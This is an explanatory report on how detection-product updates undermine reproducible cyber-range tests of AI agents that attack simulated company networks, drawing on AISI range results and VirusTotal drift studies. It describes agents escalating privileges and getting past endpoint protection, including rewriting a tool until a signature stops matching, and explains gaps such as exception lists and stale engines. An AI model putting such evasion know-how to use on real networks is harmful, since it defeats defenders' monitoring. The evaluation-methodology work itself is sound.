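# Signature updates and product version changes as a threat to reproducible cyber range results

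## What does a cyber range test of AI intrusion measure, and how does the defence enter the result?

A cyber range is a simulation of an organisation's computer network, including servers, workstations, user accounts and firewalls, used to practise or test attacks and defences. It runs on machines that the testers control, so a successful attack harms nobody outside. Ranges were first used to train people, and testers now also use them to find out how far an AI model can get into a network on its own.

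*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes ranges in which public-facing servers sit in an outer zone behind one firewall, and a second firewall separates that zone from the application servers and workstations inside. The attacker is an AI agent, a language model connected to software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the output. The model reads the output and chooses its next command without human input. The agent works from its own machine, commonly one running Kali Linux, an operating system that includes attack tools. In each attempt, called an intrusion run, the agent probes web applications for weaknesses, attacks Active Directory (Microsoft's system for managing users and permissions across a network), gains higher privileges on the machines it enters and moves from one to the next, trying to reach the goal the testers set.

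If nothing on the network monitors for attacks, the score of a run mostly reflects the agent's performance: whether it reached the goal, how many steps it completed, and how much time and money it used.

A detection product is software that watches computers or networks for attacks and raises alerts or blocks actions. A sensor on each protected machine records activity such as programs starting, files changing and connections opening. When the activity matches a signature or rule, the product may send an alert to a security analyst's console. It may also kill the program, quarantine the file or, in the most severe cases, cut the machine off from the rest of the network. Which activity triggers a response depends on the signatures, the behavioural rules, the program that applies them and often the supplier's servers, and suppliers change all of these on their own schedule.

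### Alerts and blocks

If the range includes a detection product, testers can report a second set of outcomes, which depend on the defence as much as on the attacker. These outcomes also depend on whether the product only raises alerts (an alert-only set-up) or also blocks activity (a blocking set-up).

| Outcome | Alert-only set-up | Blocking set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Was the run detected? | Yes, if any alert fired on the agent's activity | The same, and a block normally counts as a detection |
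| Time to first alert | Depends on the rules and on the order in which the agent does things | The same, unless a silent block has already diverted the agent |
| Number of alerts | Builds up over the whole attack | Rises if the agent keeps retrying, falls if the run ends early |
| Actions blocked | Always zero | Depends on the product and on the agent's persistence |
| Steps completed before containment | No value, unless a person or another program acts on the alerts | Testers can observe it directly |

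Palmer and Chen, in a guide from the security supplier Elastic, give an example of the alert-only kind. They build a practice range with Elastic's sensors on its machines, set the product to "Detect mode" and stream the alerts to a central system for study. The attack runs to its end, and the defenders get a full record of which parts their rules caught. This arrangement is very convenient for measuring an AI agent because, as long as nobody acts on the alerts, the agent gets as far as it would without the product, except in the occasional case where it notices the sensor and becomes cautious. If the supplier updates the product between two runs, the detection figures may change, but the attack figures should not.

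Blocking removes that separation. Suppose an agent tries to copy login secrets out of a server's memory. In an alert-only range, the copy works, the console shows one alert, and ten minutes later the agent logs in to another machine with a stolen password. In a blocking range, the copy fails. The agent might try a second tool, rewrite the first one until the signature no longer matches it, or give up on that server and search shared folders for passwords. Each of these choices changes the rest of the attack and the alerts it sets off. One new signature that blocks the agent at step 9 can therefore alter the record of every later step. The block may even help the agent by leading it to find a quicker route.

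People or other AI agents can also monitor the product's alerts. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the defenders are agents on separate machines, with administrative access to the monitoring systems. When such a defender reads the alerts, even a product that only raises alerts changes the attack, though more slowly and through the defender's judgement. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, calls for evaluations to move beyond passive targets and include active defenders.

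### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading AI models before and after their release. In 2026 it published results from two very different ranges, The Last Ones in April and Zero Energy in December.

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

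AISI stated that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tooling, and that models were not penalised for actions that would have set off alerts. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* repeated this caveat in full. Shorter descriptions can mislead, partly because the institute's own shorthand varies. The April post has "weakly defended", while AISI's later *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* has "undefended". Since the April post says there was no defensive tooling, "weakly defended" must refer to how the network was configured. The entire second set of outcomes is therefore missing for The Last Ones, and an agent's score did not depend on how much noise it made.

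AISI argued that, as models improved, ranges without defences would no longer distinguish the strongest models from one another. It announced plans for ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection (detection software on individual machines) and real-time incident response.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the Zero Energy range as having stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the fullest press account of the technical report, describes a simulated company doing sensitive commercial research. The company has three separate Active Directory forests (independent collections of accounts and machines) for corporate, management and research use. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for privileged work, and internal traffic is signed or encrypted.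 The agent started on a Kali Linux machine with network access but no credentials for the company's systems. Its goal was to recover the password hash of the research network's built-in Administrator account. The hash is a scrambled form of the password, and an attacker who has it can control the Windows systems on that network.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and that the older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, with its twelfth cut short by an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, never succeeded. Zorz gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse for these tests.

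Zorz reports that the range had automated endpoint protection but no security operations centre (the team that watches a company's alerts) and no incident response by humans or AI. The press accounts do not name the endpoint product or specify whether it blocked actions or only logged them. If it only logged them, it had no effect on the attack because no one was reading the log, and the range was harder than The Last Ones, which lacked such tools, only because of its architecture and configuration. If it blocked actions, both Astra models got past a working product every time, and their hours and dollars include any time and money this took. Blocking is more likely because "endpoint protection" usually means software that blocks, but this is an inference from the label. Either way, as Thesis9 notes, the result does not show whether the models could have evaded a team that was looking for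 them.

Other features of the set-up made the range easier than intended. AISI turned off a group of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, which shields login secrets, because these worked badly on nested virtual machines. A router misconfiguration let the models pose as machines already inside the network and reach protected services directly. The systems also ran with security patches from before September 2026. All of these choices and mistakes in the defence affect what it means for a model to have "solved Zero Energy".

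### Repeatable and comparable

A test is repeatable if the same set-up gives the same result. With AI agents, this can be true only of averages over many runs. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones three times and failed seven times, although no detection product was present to cause the difference. Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of the average, because with 3 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65%.

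Repeating a run also requires resetting the range to its starting state. RAND observed one AI model using progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money. If testers don't reset the range properly, the model tested second will look better than it should. But a detection product can also carry over old alerts or leave a machine in isolation, which may put the second model at a disadvantage.

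A test is comparable if it measures different models in the same way. Comparability is what matters when models are released months apart, because people want to know whether the new model is better, and by how much. Few care whether last spring's model would score the same today. On a separate suite of shorter tasks, AISI already limits every model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). It accepts that this understates what recent models can do, because a fixed budget keeps results comparable over time.

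The same post gives a small example of how an unchanging defence makes results easier to interpret. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a later saved version of the same model, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier one. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems that had defeated the earlier version, in 3 of 10. With so few runs, luck could easily explain the rise from 3 to 6, but an updated detection product could not, because there was none. AISI could attribute the Cooling Tower result to the newer checkpoint without first checking whether the defence had changed.

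In a defended range that question comes first. Write S(m, d) for the average number of steps that model m completes against the defence as it stood on date d. Testers who run an old model in spring and a new one in autumn have measured S(old, spring) and S(new, autumn). The gap between them splits in two:

S(new, autumn) − S(old, spring) = [S(new, autumn) − S(old, autumn)] + [S(old, autumn) − S(old, spring)]

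The first bracket is the difference between the models against the same defence, which is what the testers want to measure. The second is the effect of product drift, the change in a detection product's behaviour between runs caused by its supplier's updates. Both brackets contain S(old, autumn), which nobody has measured. If both models completed 18 steps, the new one could therefore still be better or worse than the old one. It would be six steps better if the autumn product would have limited the old model to 12, and it might be worse if the product had become laxer. In an alert-only range with no responders, the second bracket should be close to zero for steps completed, but the same calculation can still be badly wrong for the number of alerts.

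The published Zero Energy results probably had little exposure to product updates. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) dates the GPT-6.2 Astra tests to 10–13 November, so the product had at most four days to change between that model's runs. But GPT-6 Astra's median run took nearly two days, long enough for a product with daily updates to change partway through. Thesis9 reports that internet access was off throughout. If that applied to the protected machines as well as the agent's, the product could not have received updates directly from the supplier, or verdicts from the supplier's servers, during a run.

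AISI expects to test models from other laboratories. Thesis9 reports that the institute plans to do this on Zero Energy, and that the range's next version will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start with a foothold inside. AISI chose that change and can describe it, but the supplier of the endpoint protection decides how that software changes. If another laboratory's model fails next spring where GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded, AISI will need to know whether the endpoint protection is still the same as it was in November.

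## Which parts of a detection product change, and how often?

Suppose an agent copies a password-stealing program onto a workstation and starts it. The sensor records the new file and the new process. The sensor's engine then checks them against the detection content: signatures of known malicious files, rules describing suspicious behaviour, exception lists for harmless programs, and trained models that score unfamiliar files. The sensor may also request a verdict from the supplier's servers (cloud-delivered protection). If the evidence is strong enough, some products cut off the machine or the user's account without instruction from the operator (autonomous response). Meanwhile, the sensor forwards its records to a central log-analysis system, which searches them using a separate set of rules.

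The supplier replaces some of these six layers several times a day and others about once a month, while a few change only when the operator upgrades. The suppliers of Microsoft Defender, CrowdStrike Falcon and Elastic Defend publish enough about their updates to compare the three products.

### Detection content

Microsoft calls its detection content "security intelligence", formerly "signatures" or "definitions". Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment* describes two streams of updates. New software and drivers go out monthly, after weeks of testing, while security intelligence can go out several times a day. Microsoft keeps security intelligence updates away from the kernel, the core of the operating system, so that a faulty update is less likely to crash the machine.

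CrowdStrike sends its frequently updated content in numbered "channel files", which the sensor stores on the machine's disk. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), the files change several times a day as the company discovers new attack techniques.

Elastic updates different types of content at different rates. According to an answer on the company's forum, under the question *How often does Elastic Defend integration auto update signatures*, exception lists come out daily, roughly Monday to Thursday. Behavioural rules change twice a month, and the models that score Windows and Mac programs change monthly. YARA rules (text patterns for recognising families of malware) and ransomware protection change when Elastic sees a need. These figures are best read as a guide, since the schedule isn't rigid, according to the same answer, and Elastic's *Configure updates for protection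 artifacts* mentions only "regular" automatic updates. The forum answer also gives an hourly interval for the sensor's checks for new content, which is still the default in Elastic's reference for advanced settings. In a range with internet access, a sensor would make about 42 such checks during a run as long as GPT-6 Astra's median on Zero Energy.

Newer content can catch less. Elastic updates its exception lists most often, and these suppress false alarms from the malware models. Suppose a model flags a legitimate remote-administration tool that the agent uses in a spring run. If Elastic adds that file to the list in July, the alert will be missing from an autumn run even if the agent does the same thing.

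Testing a product may change what it detects later. By default, Elastic's sensor can send samples of unknown malware files to the company, which uses them to improve its protections. If an AI agent writes its own attack tool during a spring run, the sensor may send the company a copy. If a similar tool fails in autumn, the earlier run could be part of the reason, and the tester would have no easy way to find out.

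### The engine and the sensor

Microsoft ships Defender's engine inside the security intelligence package and releases a new engine version each month. It also updates the platform, meaning the antivirus service's program files and drivers, each month, but separately. According to Microsoft's release history for autumn 2025, the August engine came out on 16 September and the August platform a day later. The gap was 13 days for the September versions (8 and 21 October) and 11 days for the October versions (6 and 17 November). A machine that installed every update promptly would have run a new engine on the previous month's platform for 25 days in total. Microsoft's list of later releases shows that monthly updates continued from January to April 2026.

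Most of the release notes concern crashes, memory use and speed, which a tester might reasonably ignore. But the September 2025 notes include a fix for how Defender handled exclusions based on a threat's severity. The bug could make the engine misidentify threats and skip serious ones. In a range with such exclusions, the same attack might go undetected before the fix and raise an alert after it, even with identical signatures. The October notes describe a network inspection service that could get stuck when it used too much memory and now restarts instead.

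Defender may also postpone a platform update while certain other protection features are monitoring programs, then retry after a restart. So restarting the range between two runs could change the platform version.

Defender's engine version can also differ between operating systems in the same month. Microsoft's April 2026 release for Windows had engine 1.1.26040.8, while an April release for Linux had 1.1.26010.1004 and one for macOS had 1.1.25100.4000. The third number follows the year and month, so the Linux engine dated from January and the macOS engine from the previous October. In a mixed network, "Defender, April 2026" could therefore refer to any of these three engines.

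Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's product for organisations, also has an endpoint detection and response (EDR) sensor, which records behaviour to detect attacks in progress rather than bad files. Until recently, updates to this sensor came with the monthly Windows security update, so testers who held Windows at one version also held the sensor at one version. Microsoft (2026) told customers in June that it was moving sensor updates to Microsoft Update, its general channel for updating Microsoft software, so that they no longer depend on the Windows release. The move began with Windows 10 in late May. Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (2026) reports that Windows 11 and other versions were to follow later in the year. A range with both Windows 10 and Windows 11 machines could therefore have received sensor updates by two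 routes that summer. The new updates usually need no restart, so the sensor can change in the middle of a run.

CrowdStrike releases new Falcon sensors far less often than channel files. According to a support page from Mount Holyoke College, which uses Falcon, about ten come out a year, with none in June or December. A slower track for long-term use gets new versions in those two months. The intervals are uneven. According to notices from Macnica (2025), a distributor of CrowdStrike's products, Windows sensor 7.25 came out on 16 May 2025 and version 7.28 was out by 6 August. Version 7.29 took another ten weeks.

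A short version number such as 7.28 does not fully identify the software, either. Macnica's *CrowdStrike Update for October 2025* (2025) describes repairs to six Windows sensor versions on 9 October, a week before 7.29 came out. One repair stopped a scan from quarantining arbitrary files. CrowdStrike replaced build 7.28.20006 with 7.28.20008 and removed the old build from its download and update settings. Two runs on "Falcon 7.28", one in September and one in late October, may therefore have used different builds.

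Detection products differ in how they deliver machine-learning models. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the models on its sensor are part of the sensor release and never arrive from the cloud between releases. A tester who keeps the Falcon sensor at one version therefore also keeps the same models. Elastic Defend's models arrive monthly as separate files, so the sensor's version number doesn't show which model was in use.

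The table applies the documented rates of change to the six months from 1 May to 31 October, about the gap between a spring run and an autumn run. It counts "several times a day" as three times a day.

| Updates in six months | Microsoft Defender | CrowdStrike Falcon | Elastic Defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest content | About 550 | About 550 | About 105 exception lists |
| Behavioural rules | Within the fastest content | Within the fastest content | About 12 |
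| Trained models | No separate pace given | About 5, with the sensor | About 6 |
| Engine | 6 | About 5, with the sensor | With version upgrades |
| Platform or sensor | 6 | About 5 | With version upgrades |

Most of these updates will have nothing to do with the techniques a given agent uses, but nobody can tell from the count which ones do.

### Verdicts from the supplier's servers

Cloud-delivered protection can change faster than anything on the machine. Defender periodically downloads "dynamic" security intelligence from Microsoft's servers, on top of the regular updates. Microsoft says it can correct problems with its detection content through the cloud within minutes. If it withdraws a faulty detection at noon, a run that starts at 11:55 and one that starts at 12:05 may face different defences.

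An operator can also set Defender to fetch updates after certain cloud-delivered protection events. The agent's own activity can then trigger an update. For example, trying a tool at step 6 might prompt a download, so the agent faces newer content at step 7.

Elastic uses its cloud service partly to suppress false alarms. Before the sensor raises a malware alert or blocks a file on Windows or macOS, it checks with Elastic whether the detection is a known false alarm. A change on Elastic's servers can therefore prevent an alert or let a file run, even if nothing on the machine has changed.

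In a range without internet access, such as Zero Energy, the effect of losing the cloud layer depends on the product. Defender loses detections that rely on Microsoft's servers, while Elastic Defend loses its check for false alarms and, Elastic warns, may produce more of them. An isolated range could make Defender look weaker and Elastic Defend look noisier than they would in an ordinary company.

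### Autonomous response

Microsoft introduced its version of autonomous response, automatic attack disruption, in November 2022. It combines signals from several products that cover email, user accounts, applications, devices and networks, and acts when Microsoft's systems detect an attack in progress with high confidence.

The list of possible actions has grown. Microsoft later added user containment, which stops a compromised account from reaching other machines, regardless of its privileges. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* also reports the addition of containment adapted to the role of a critical machine and blocking of malicious network addresses. These additions follow no regular schedule, and any one of them could end an agent's run at a step where earlier agents carried on.

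*Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, a post on the security blog trackr.live, explains that when Defender "contains" a device, one of its existing actions, the organisation's other protected machines block communication with that device. The suspect machine itself does no blocking, so containment works even against a machine with no sensor, which in a range could include the agent's own Kali Linux machine. Containment is stronger when more of the other machines run Defender. An agent might still reach an old server without a sensor after every workstation had blocked it.

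The blog is a weak source for Microsoft's plans, but Microsoft's documents confirm that autonomous response depends on the sensor. The action that contains a user requires sensor version 10.8470 or later. So a machine with an older sensor may not carry out a new action that Microsoft adds on its servers.

### Rules in the central system

Operators have the most control over the central log-analysis layer, the SIEM (security information and event management) system. They can write their own rules, and Elastic also supplies prebuilt ones. New versions of the prebuilt rules normally take effect only when somebody installs them, so how often the rules change depends on both the operator and Elastic.

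An error in some versions of Elastic's software removed that control. According to Elastic's release notes for version 8.16, installing Elastic Defend through a new policy, a set of settings for a group of machines, upgraded all installed prebuilt rules to their latest versions. The upgraded rules lost any exceptions and actions that users had added. A tester who added a group of workstations to the range between two runs might have unintentionally replaced every prebuilt rule. Elastic fixed the error in versions 8.17.6, 8.18.1 and 9.0.1.

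Central rules can also stop working when nobody has changed them, because they depend on specific data from the sensor. In version 8.11, Elastic's sensor began to report Linux process capabilities, the special permissions a program holds. Version 8.14 turned this reporting off by default to reduce data volume. Some central rules need that data, so upgrading from 8.13 to 8.14 could stop them from raising alerts. The behavioural rules that run on the sensor itself were not affected.

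Later upgrades reduced the number of records further. Since version 8.15 the sensor has by default dropped repeated records of similar small network connections, and since 8.18 it has merged related process events into fewer records. A rule that counts events, such as one that fires after 20 connections, might fire later or never. Elastic also maintains a changing set of filters that stop the sensor from sending routine events. If a new filter matches something the agent does, that event never reaches the central rule.

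### How new content depends on older programs

Detection content needs an engine that can interpret it. Microsoft (2024) announced in March that it would support only recent engines. Its first reason was that new security intelligence relies on newer engine logic. It warned that many new detections would not trigger on engines from six months to more than two years old, and that a new platform might crash if the engine was too old to handle its functions.

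A machine with a spring engine and autumn content matches neither the spring product nor the autumn product, because it has the autumn signatures on disk but some of them do nothing. A tester who checks only the content version would think the machine was fully up to date.

CrowdStrike's detection updates depend on the sensor version by design. Each sensor release includes "template types", which work like forms with fixed fields. One template type might have fields for the name of a program, the file it opens and the user who started it. CrowdStrike's engineers later fill in the fields with the values they want to detect, which creates a "template instance". Channel files deliver the instance to the sensor, where a component called the Content Interpreter compares it with activity on the machine. Engineers can thus add a detection within hours, but it works only on machines whose sensor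 already has a suitable template type.

Elastic also ties content to the program version. By default, a sensor fetches its list of content files from an address that includes the sensor's version number. Machines on different versions therefore request different lists, although the lists may largely overlap.

Content updates can also address faults in the program. Some versions of Elastic Defend could crash on Windows when they generated several ransomware alerts. On 24 February 2025, Elastic reduced the problem with a content update, which machines connected to the internet received automatically. Operators of isolated networks had to install it themselves. An isolated range might therefore have lost its defence when several alerts came at once, while a connected range on the same sensor version kept it.

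Sensors must also stay compatible with the supplier's servers. In *Alert for Upcoming CrowdStrike Certificate Rotation*, Red Canary warned that older Falcon sensors did not support CrowdStrike's new certificates and would need an update. Sensors use certificates to confirm that they are talking to the real server, so an old sensor may lose part of its protection even if only the server changes.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update of 19 July 2024

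One CrowdStrike update made this dependence between content and sensor visible worldwide. On 28 February 2024, the company released Windows sensor 7.11, which included a new template type for named pipes. Windows programs use named pipes to exchange data, and attackers use them too. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template type had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

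The missing value caused no harm for more than four months. CrowdStrike released one template instance on 5 March and three more in April, all in channel file 291. Each had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches any value, so the sensor never needed to look for the missing one. The pre-release tests also used wildcards there.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more instances, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. That instance passed the Content Validator, the program that checks content before release, because that program was written for 21 values. On customers' machines, the Content Interpreter tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty content 78 minutes after releasing it.

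What happened to a Windows machine that morning depended on its sensor version and on when it was online:

| Machine | Result |
|---|---|
| Sensor older than 7.11, online throughout | No crash |
| Sensor 7.11, online at 04:30 and received the update | Crash |
| Sensor 7.11, first switched on at 06:00 | No crash |
| Sensor 7.11, no internet connection | No crash, and no new content |

If a tester had restored the same saved range at 04:15 and again at 06:00 that morning, with identical Windows and sensor versions, the workstations might have crashed before the agent reached them in the first run but would have worked normally in the second. The recorded sensor version alone would not have explained the difference.

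The update could have changed a tester's results even if it had not caused the crash. CrowdStrike had designed it to detect malicious named pipes in common command-and-control frameworks, the toolkits attackers use to control machines they have broken into. An agent that used such a toolkit could have gone undetected on 18 July and been caught on 19 July.

What Falcon detected on the following days is also unclear. The technical post of 20 July says that CrowdStrike corrected the defect by updating the content of file 291, while the preliminary review of 24 July says that the company reverted it. Neither says whether the new detection remained in place. CrowdStrike then changed the Content Validator to accept only wildcards in the 21st field, which limited what new rules of this kind could look for. A sensor fix due by 9 August supplied the missing value. Between 18 July and mid-August, Falcon's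 handling of named pipes changed several times on machines that still reported version 7.11 or later.

### Why two machines can differ on the same day

CrowdStrike concluded in its analysis that each template instance should be released in stages. New content now goes to a small group of machines first, then to successively larger groups, with time at each stage to look for crashes or a surge of false alarms. This is a sensible way to protect customers from another worldwide failure, but it creates a problem for testers. On 19 July, machines received the faulty content within minutes of being online, whereas with staged release, different machines normally have different content until the rollout ends.

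CrowdStrike's *content_update_policy*, a guide for administrators, describes four categories of content. An organisation can assign groups of machines to early access or general release, or delay updates by up to 72 hours after general release. If several updates are released each day, a server on a three-day delay may be ten or more updates behind a workstation in the same range.

Microsoft has used staged release for longer. Its monthly engine and platform updates go first to a beta channel and then to a preview channel, before Microsoft extends them from 10% to 100% of the remaining machines. Security intelligence goes through its own staged cycle several times a day. A guide from Microsoft gives an example from spring 2023, when four channels had four different versions of the platform:

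| Channel | Platform version |
|---|---|
| Beta | 4.18.2304.4 |
| Preview | 4.18.2303.8 |
| Staged | 4.18.2303.7 |
| Broad | 4.18.2302.7 |

If the operator doesn't choose a channel, Microsoft assigns one to each device, possibly one that gets updates early. Elastic also releases content in stages by default. Since version 8.18, operators have been able to choose a "rapid" channel, which gets new content immediately, or a "stable" one, which waits until the staged rollout finishes.

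A range can be likely to contain a mix of versions even when few machines have received an update. Suppose 20 machines each get updates directly from the supplier, on a day when a new version has reached 10% of all machines. If each machine's place in the queue is independent, the probability that none of the 20 has the new version is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and the probability that all 20 have it is practically zero. The range therefore has about an 88% chance of containing both versions. Real assignments may not be independent, since machines with the same settings could be in the same group, which would make mixtures less common.

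In a range that mixes old and new versions, an agent moving from machine to machine may find that a tool blocked on one workstation works on the next. The number of steps it completes then depends partly on which machine it tries first. If the testers rebuild the range for the next run, the supplier may treat the rebuilt machines as new devices and give them different places in the update queue. The old and new versions could then end up on different machines, even if both runs took place on the same afternoon.

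## How much do detection results change when the attack stays the same?

Researchers can measure product drift directly by testing a detection product on the same file or attack on different days and comparing the results. They have done this with hundreds of millions of scans of unchanged files, which are cheap to store and easy to resubmit. Repeating a whole intrusion is slow and expensive, and the most useful published example, from 2026, covers only 20 attack runs in nine days. The file studies are much larger but older, with most of their data from 2012 to 2019.

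### Repeated scans of unchanged files

These studies use VirusTotal, a website that scans each submitted file with antivirus engines from dozens of suppliers and lists their verdicts. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) followed 14,423 Windows program files that users first submitted on 31 August 2018. About half the files had a "malicious" verdict from at least one engine that day. The researchers had VirusTotal rescan every file daily for 396 days and analysed the verdicts of 65 engines. They counted a flip whenever an engine changed its verdict on a file from one scan to the next.

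There were 2.57 million flips among about 342 million verdicts, or roughly one flip for every 130 verdicts, so an engine nearly always gave the same answer from one day to the next. Over a year, though, 91% of the files had at least one flip. Every engine considered the other 9% harmless throughout.

The engines varied widely in how often they changed their verdicts. Three of them (AegisLab, F-Secure and VIPRE) produced more than a third of all flips. For 88% of the files, none of the five most stable engines ever changed its verdict. One of those five, Avast-Mobile, called every file harmless, so stability does not show that an engine detects malware well.

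About two-thirds of the flips were part of short glitches, in which an engine changed its verdict and changed it back at the next scan. A tester who runs an attack during a glitch could easily mistake it for a lasting change in the product.

VirusTotal also reports each engine's version number and the date of its last update, which let Zhu and colleagues look for causes:

| What changed between the two scans | Share of flips |
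|---|---|
| Newer update date, same version number | 58% |
| Newer update date, newer version number | 8% |
| Different copies of the engine answered | 3% |
| Neither the date nor the version | 15% |
| Date or version missing from the report | 15% |

Two-thirds of the flips in detection results coincided with an update, and in seven out of eight of those cases the version number stayed the same. A tester who had recorded only the version would have seen no reason for the different result.

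The 3% arose because VirusTotal runs several copies of each engine and doesn't always update them together. On one day of the study, CrowdStrike's engine changed its verdict on 3,739 files and then changed it back. The update dates suggest that a newer copy of the engine scanned the files that day and an older one the next. A range whose machines receive updates at different times could produce the same effect. The researchers had no good explanation for the 15% of flips where neither the date nor the version had changed. Some engines may give inconsistent results, in which case even a completely frozen product would not always produce the same results.

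How much the flips matter depends on how people combine the verdicts. If one "malicious" verdict out of 65 is enough to call a file malicious, 42% of the files changed category at least once during the year, compared with only 3% if two are needed. A similar problem affects intrusion runs, which usually count as detected if any alert fired. An agent that sets off 200 alerts will count as detected even if a few signatures change, but a single update can reverse the result for a careful agent that sets off one.

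### Lost detections

A flip can add or remove a detection. Gashi, Sobesto and colleagues (2014) studied the losses in *A Study of the Relationship Between Antivirus Regressions and Label Changes*. They collected 2,185 malicious files with honeypots, which are machines set up to attract attackers, and submitted them to VirusTotal daily for 135 days from November 2012. They counted a regression when one of the 46 engines missed a file it had detected the day before.

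Six engines had no regressions at all. Others lost detections constantly, as this selection shows:

| Engine | Scans in which it missed the file | Files it lost at least once | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comodo | 0.02% | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 2.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Trend Micro HouseCall | 0.4% | 537 | 626 |
| CAT-QuickHeal | 4.8% | 1,643 | 1,663 |
| MicroWorld eScan | 16.5% | 2,023 | 21,494 |

HouseCall detected the file in 99.6% of scans, but a quarter of the files had at least one period when it stopped detecting them. These periods were short and affected different files at different times, so they barely changed the average. In a range, an agent needs a particular tool to work at a particular moment, and the product's average detection rate is a poor predictor of whether it will.

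Version numbers were again a poor guide to regressions. Comodo had no regressions across the 300 releases VirusTotal recorded, while eScan had more than 21,000 with only one recorded release.

Gashi and colleagues suggest two reasons why a supplier's engine might stop detecting a file it used to detect. The supplier may withdraw a signature that caused false alarms, or it may speed up scanning by replacing many specific signatures with a few general ones that miss some files. These reasons are guesses, because the researchers could observe only the engines' output.

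The engines also renamed detections. F-Secure changed the name of a detection 2,898 times but stopped detecting only five files. Testers who match alerts by name across two runs could therefore record one "missing" alert and one "new" alert when the product had detected the same file both times.

### Two weeks in April 2019

*Maat* (Salem, Banescu and Pretschner, 2020) compared VirusTotal's reports from 12 and 26 April 2019 on 48,715 Android apps, about half of them malicious. Only 15% of the apps had identical verdicts on both dates. Just over half had at least two changes, and 23% had at least three. Other pairs of dates gave very similar results.

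Each report contained about 60 verdicts, and a change in any one of them meant that the reports no longer matched. If each verdict had a 3% chance of changing in two weeks, independently of the others, all 60 would stay the same about 16% of the time (0.97⁶⁰). The same assumption predicts two or more changes for 54% of apps, close to the 52% that Salem and colleagues found. For a range with one detection product, the relevant figure is therefore nearer 3% than 85%.

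Some of that 3% came from VirusTotal changing which engines it included in a report, rather than from changes in the engines themselves. F-Secure's score for correct detections fell from over 90% on 7 June 2019 to about 70% two weeks later, and was back at 90% by mid-July. F-Secure had changed some verdicts, but VirusTotal had also left it out of some reports, and the scoring counted a missing verdict as a failed detection.

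Salem (2020), in *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection*, separated changed verdicts from missing engines for ten malicious apps. Between late September and early November 2019, the number of engines that flagged one of these apps fell from six to one. Of the five engines that no longer flagged it, one had changed its verdict and four were missing from the report. Range testers face the same ambiguity when a sensor loses its connection, because the console shows no alerts whether the sensor detected nothing suspicious or was offline.

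Longer records exist, but they don't retest the same files. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (Joyce, Raff and Nicholas, 2022) analysed 25 million VirusTotal reports from 2006 to 2016 and found that agreement among engines rose and fell considerably from month to month. Each file had only one report, so the sample of files changed along with the engines.

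### Newer measurements

Nobody seems to have repeated the daily scans of 2018 and 2019 on the same scale. Researchers who build malware collections now expect verdicts to change. *EMBER2024* (2025) uses verdicts from a second VirusTotal query, made at least 90 days after the first. *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of Android apps, records how verdicts changed over the years.

*Breaking the Black Box* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that antivirus products still change, though fairly slowly. A fixed model's agreement with seven products fell from 97.5% to 95.9% in seven months.

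Vulnerability scanners, a related type of tool, search software for components with known weaknesses, using databases that change daily. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026) describes two evaluations of such scanners, on 28 March and 10 April 2026. For Java packages, the list of correct answers was identical on both dates, but Trivy missed ten of the 250 known vulnerabilities in March and none in April. It raised 193 false alarms both times. The change in misses must therefore have come from the scanner or its data.

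### Changes in public detection rules

Behavioural rules probably matter more than file signatures in a cyber range, but suppliers rarely publish the full history of their rules. Two large public collections do have full histories. Sigma is a community project that writes rules for searching security logs, and Splunk Security Content is a similar collection from the log-analysis company Splunk. Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, traced the histories of 6,859 rules from both.

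About 56% of the rules had at least one change to their detection logic, not just their description or formatting. More than half both gained and lost conditions over time. Long and Evans conclude that rules don't reach a final form, because their maintainers keep adjusting the balance between coverage and false alarms.

An exception for a harmless program can hide an agent's misuse of that program, as with Elastic's exception lists. If too many attacks go undetected, the maintainers may remove the exception.

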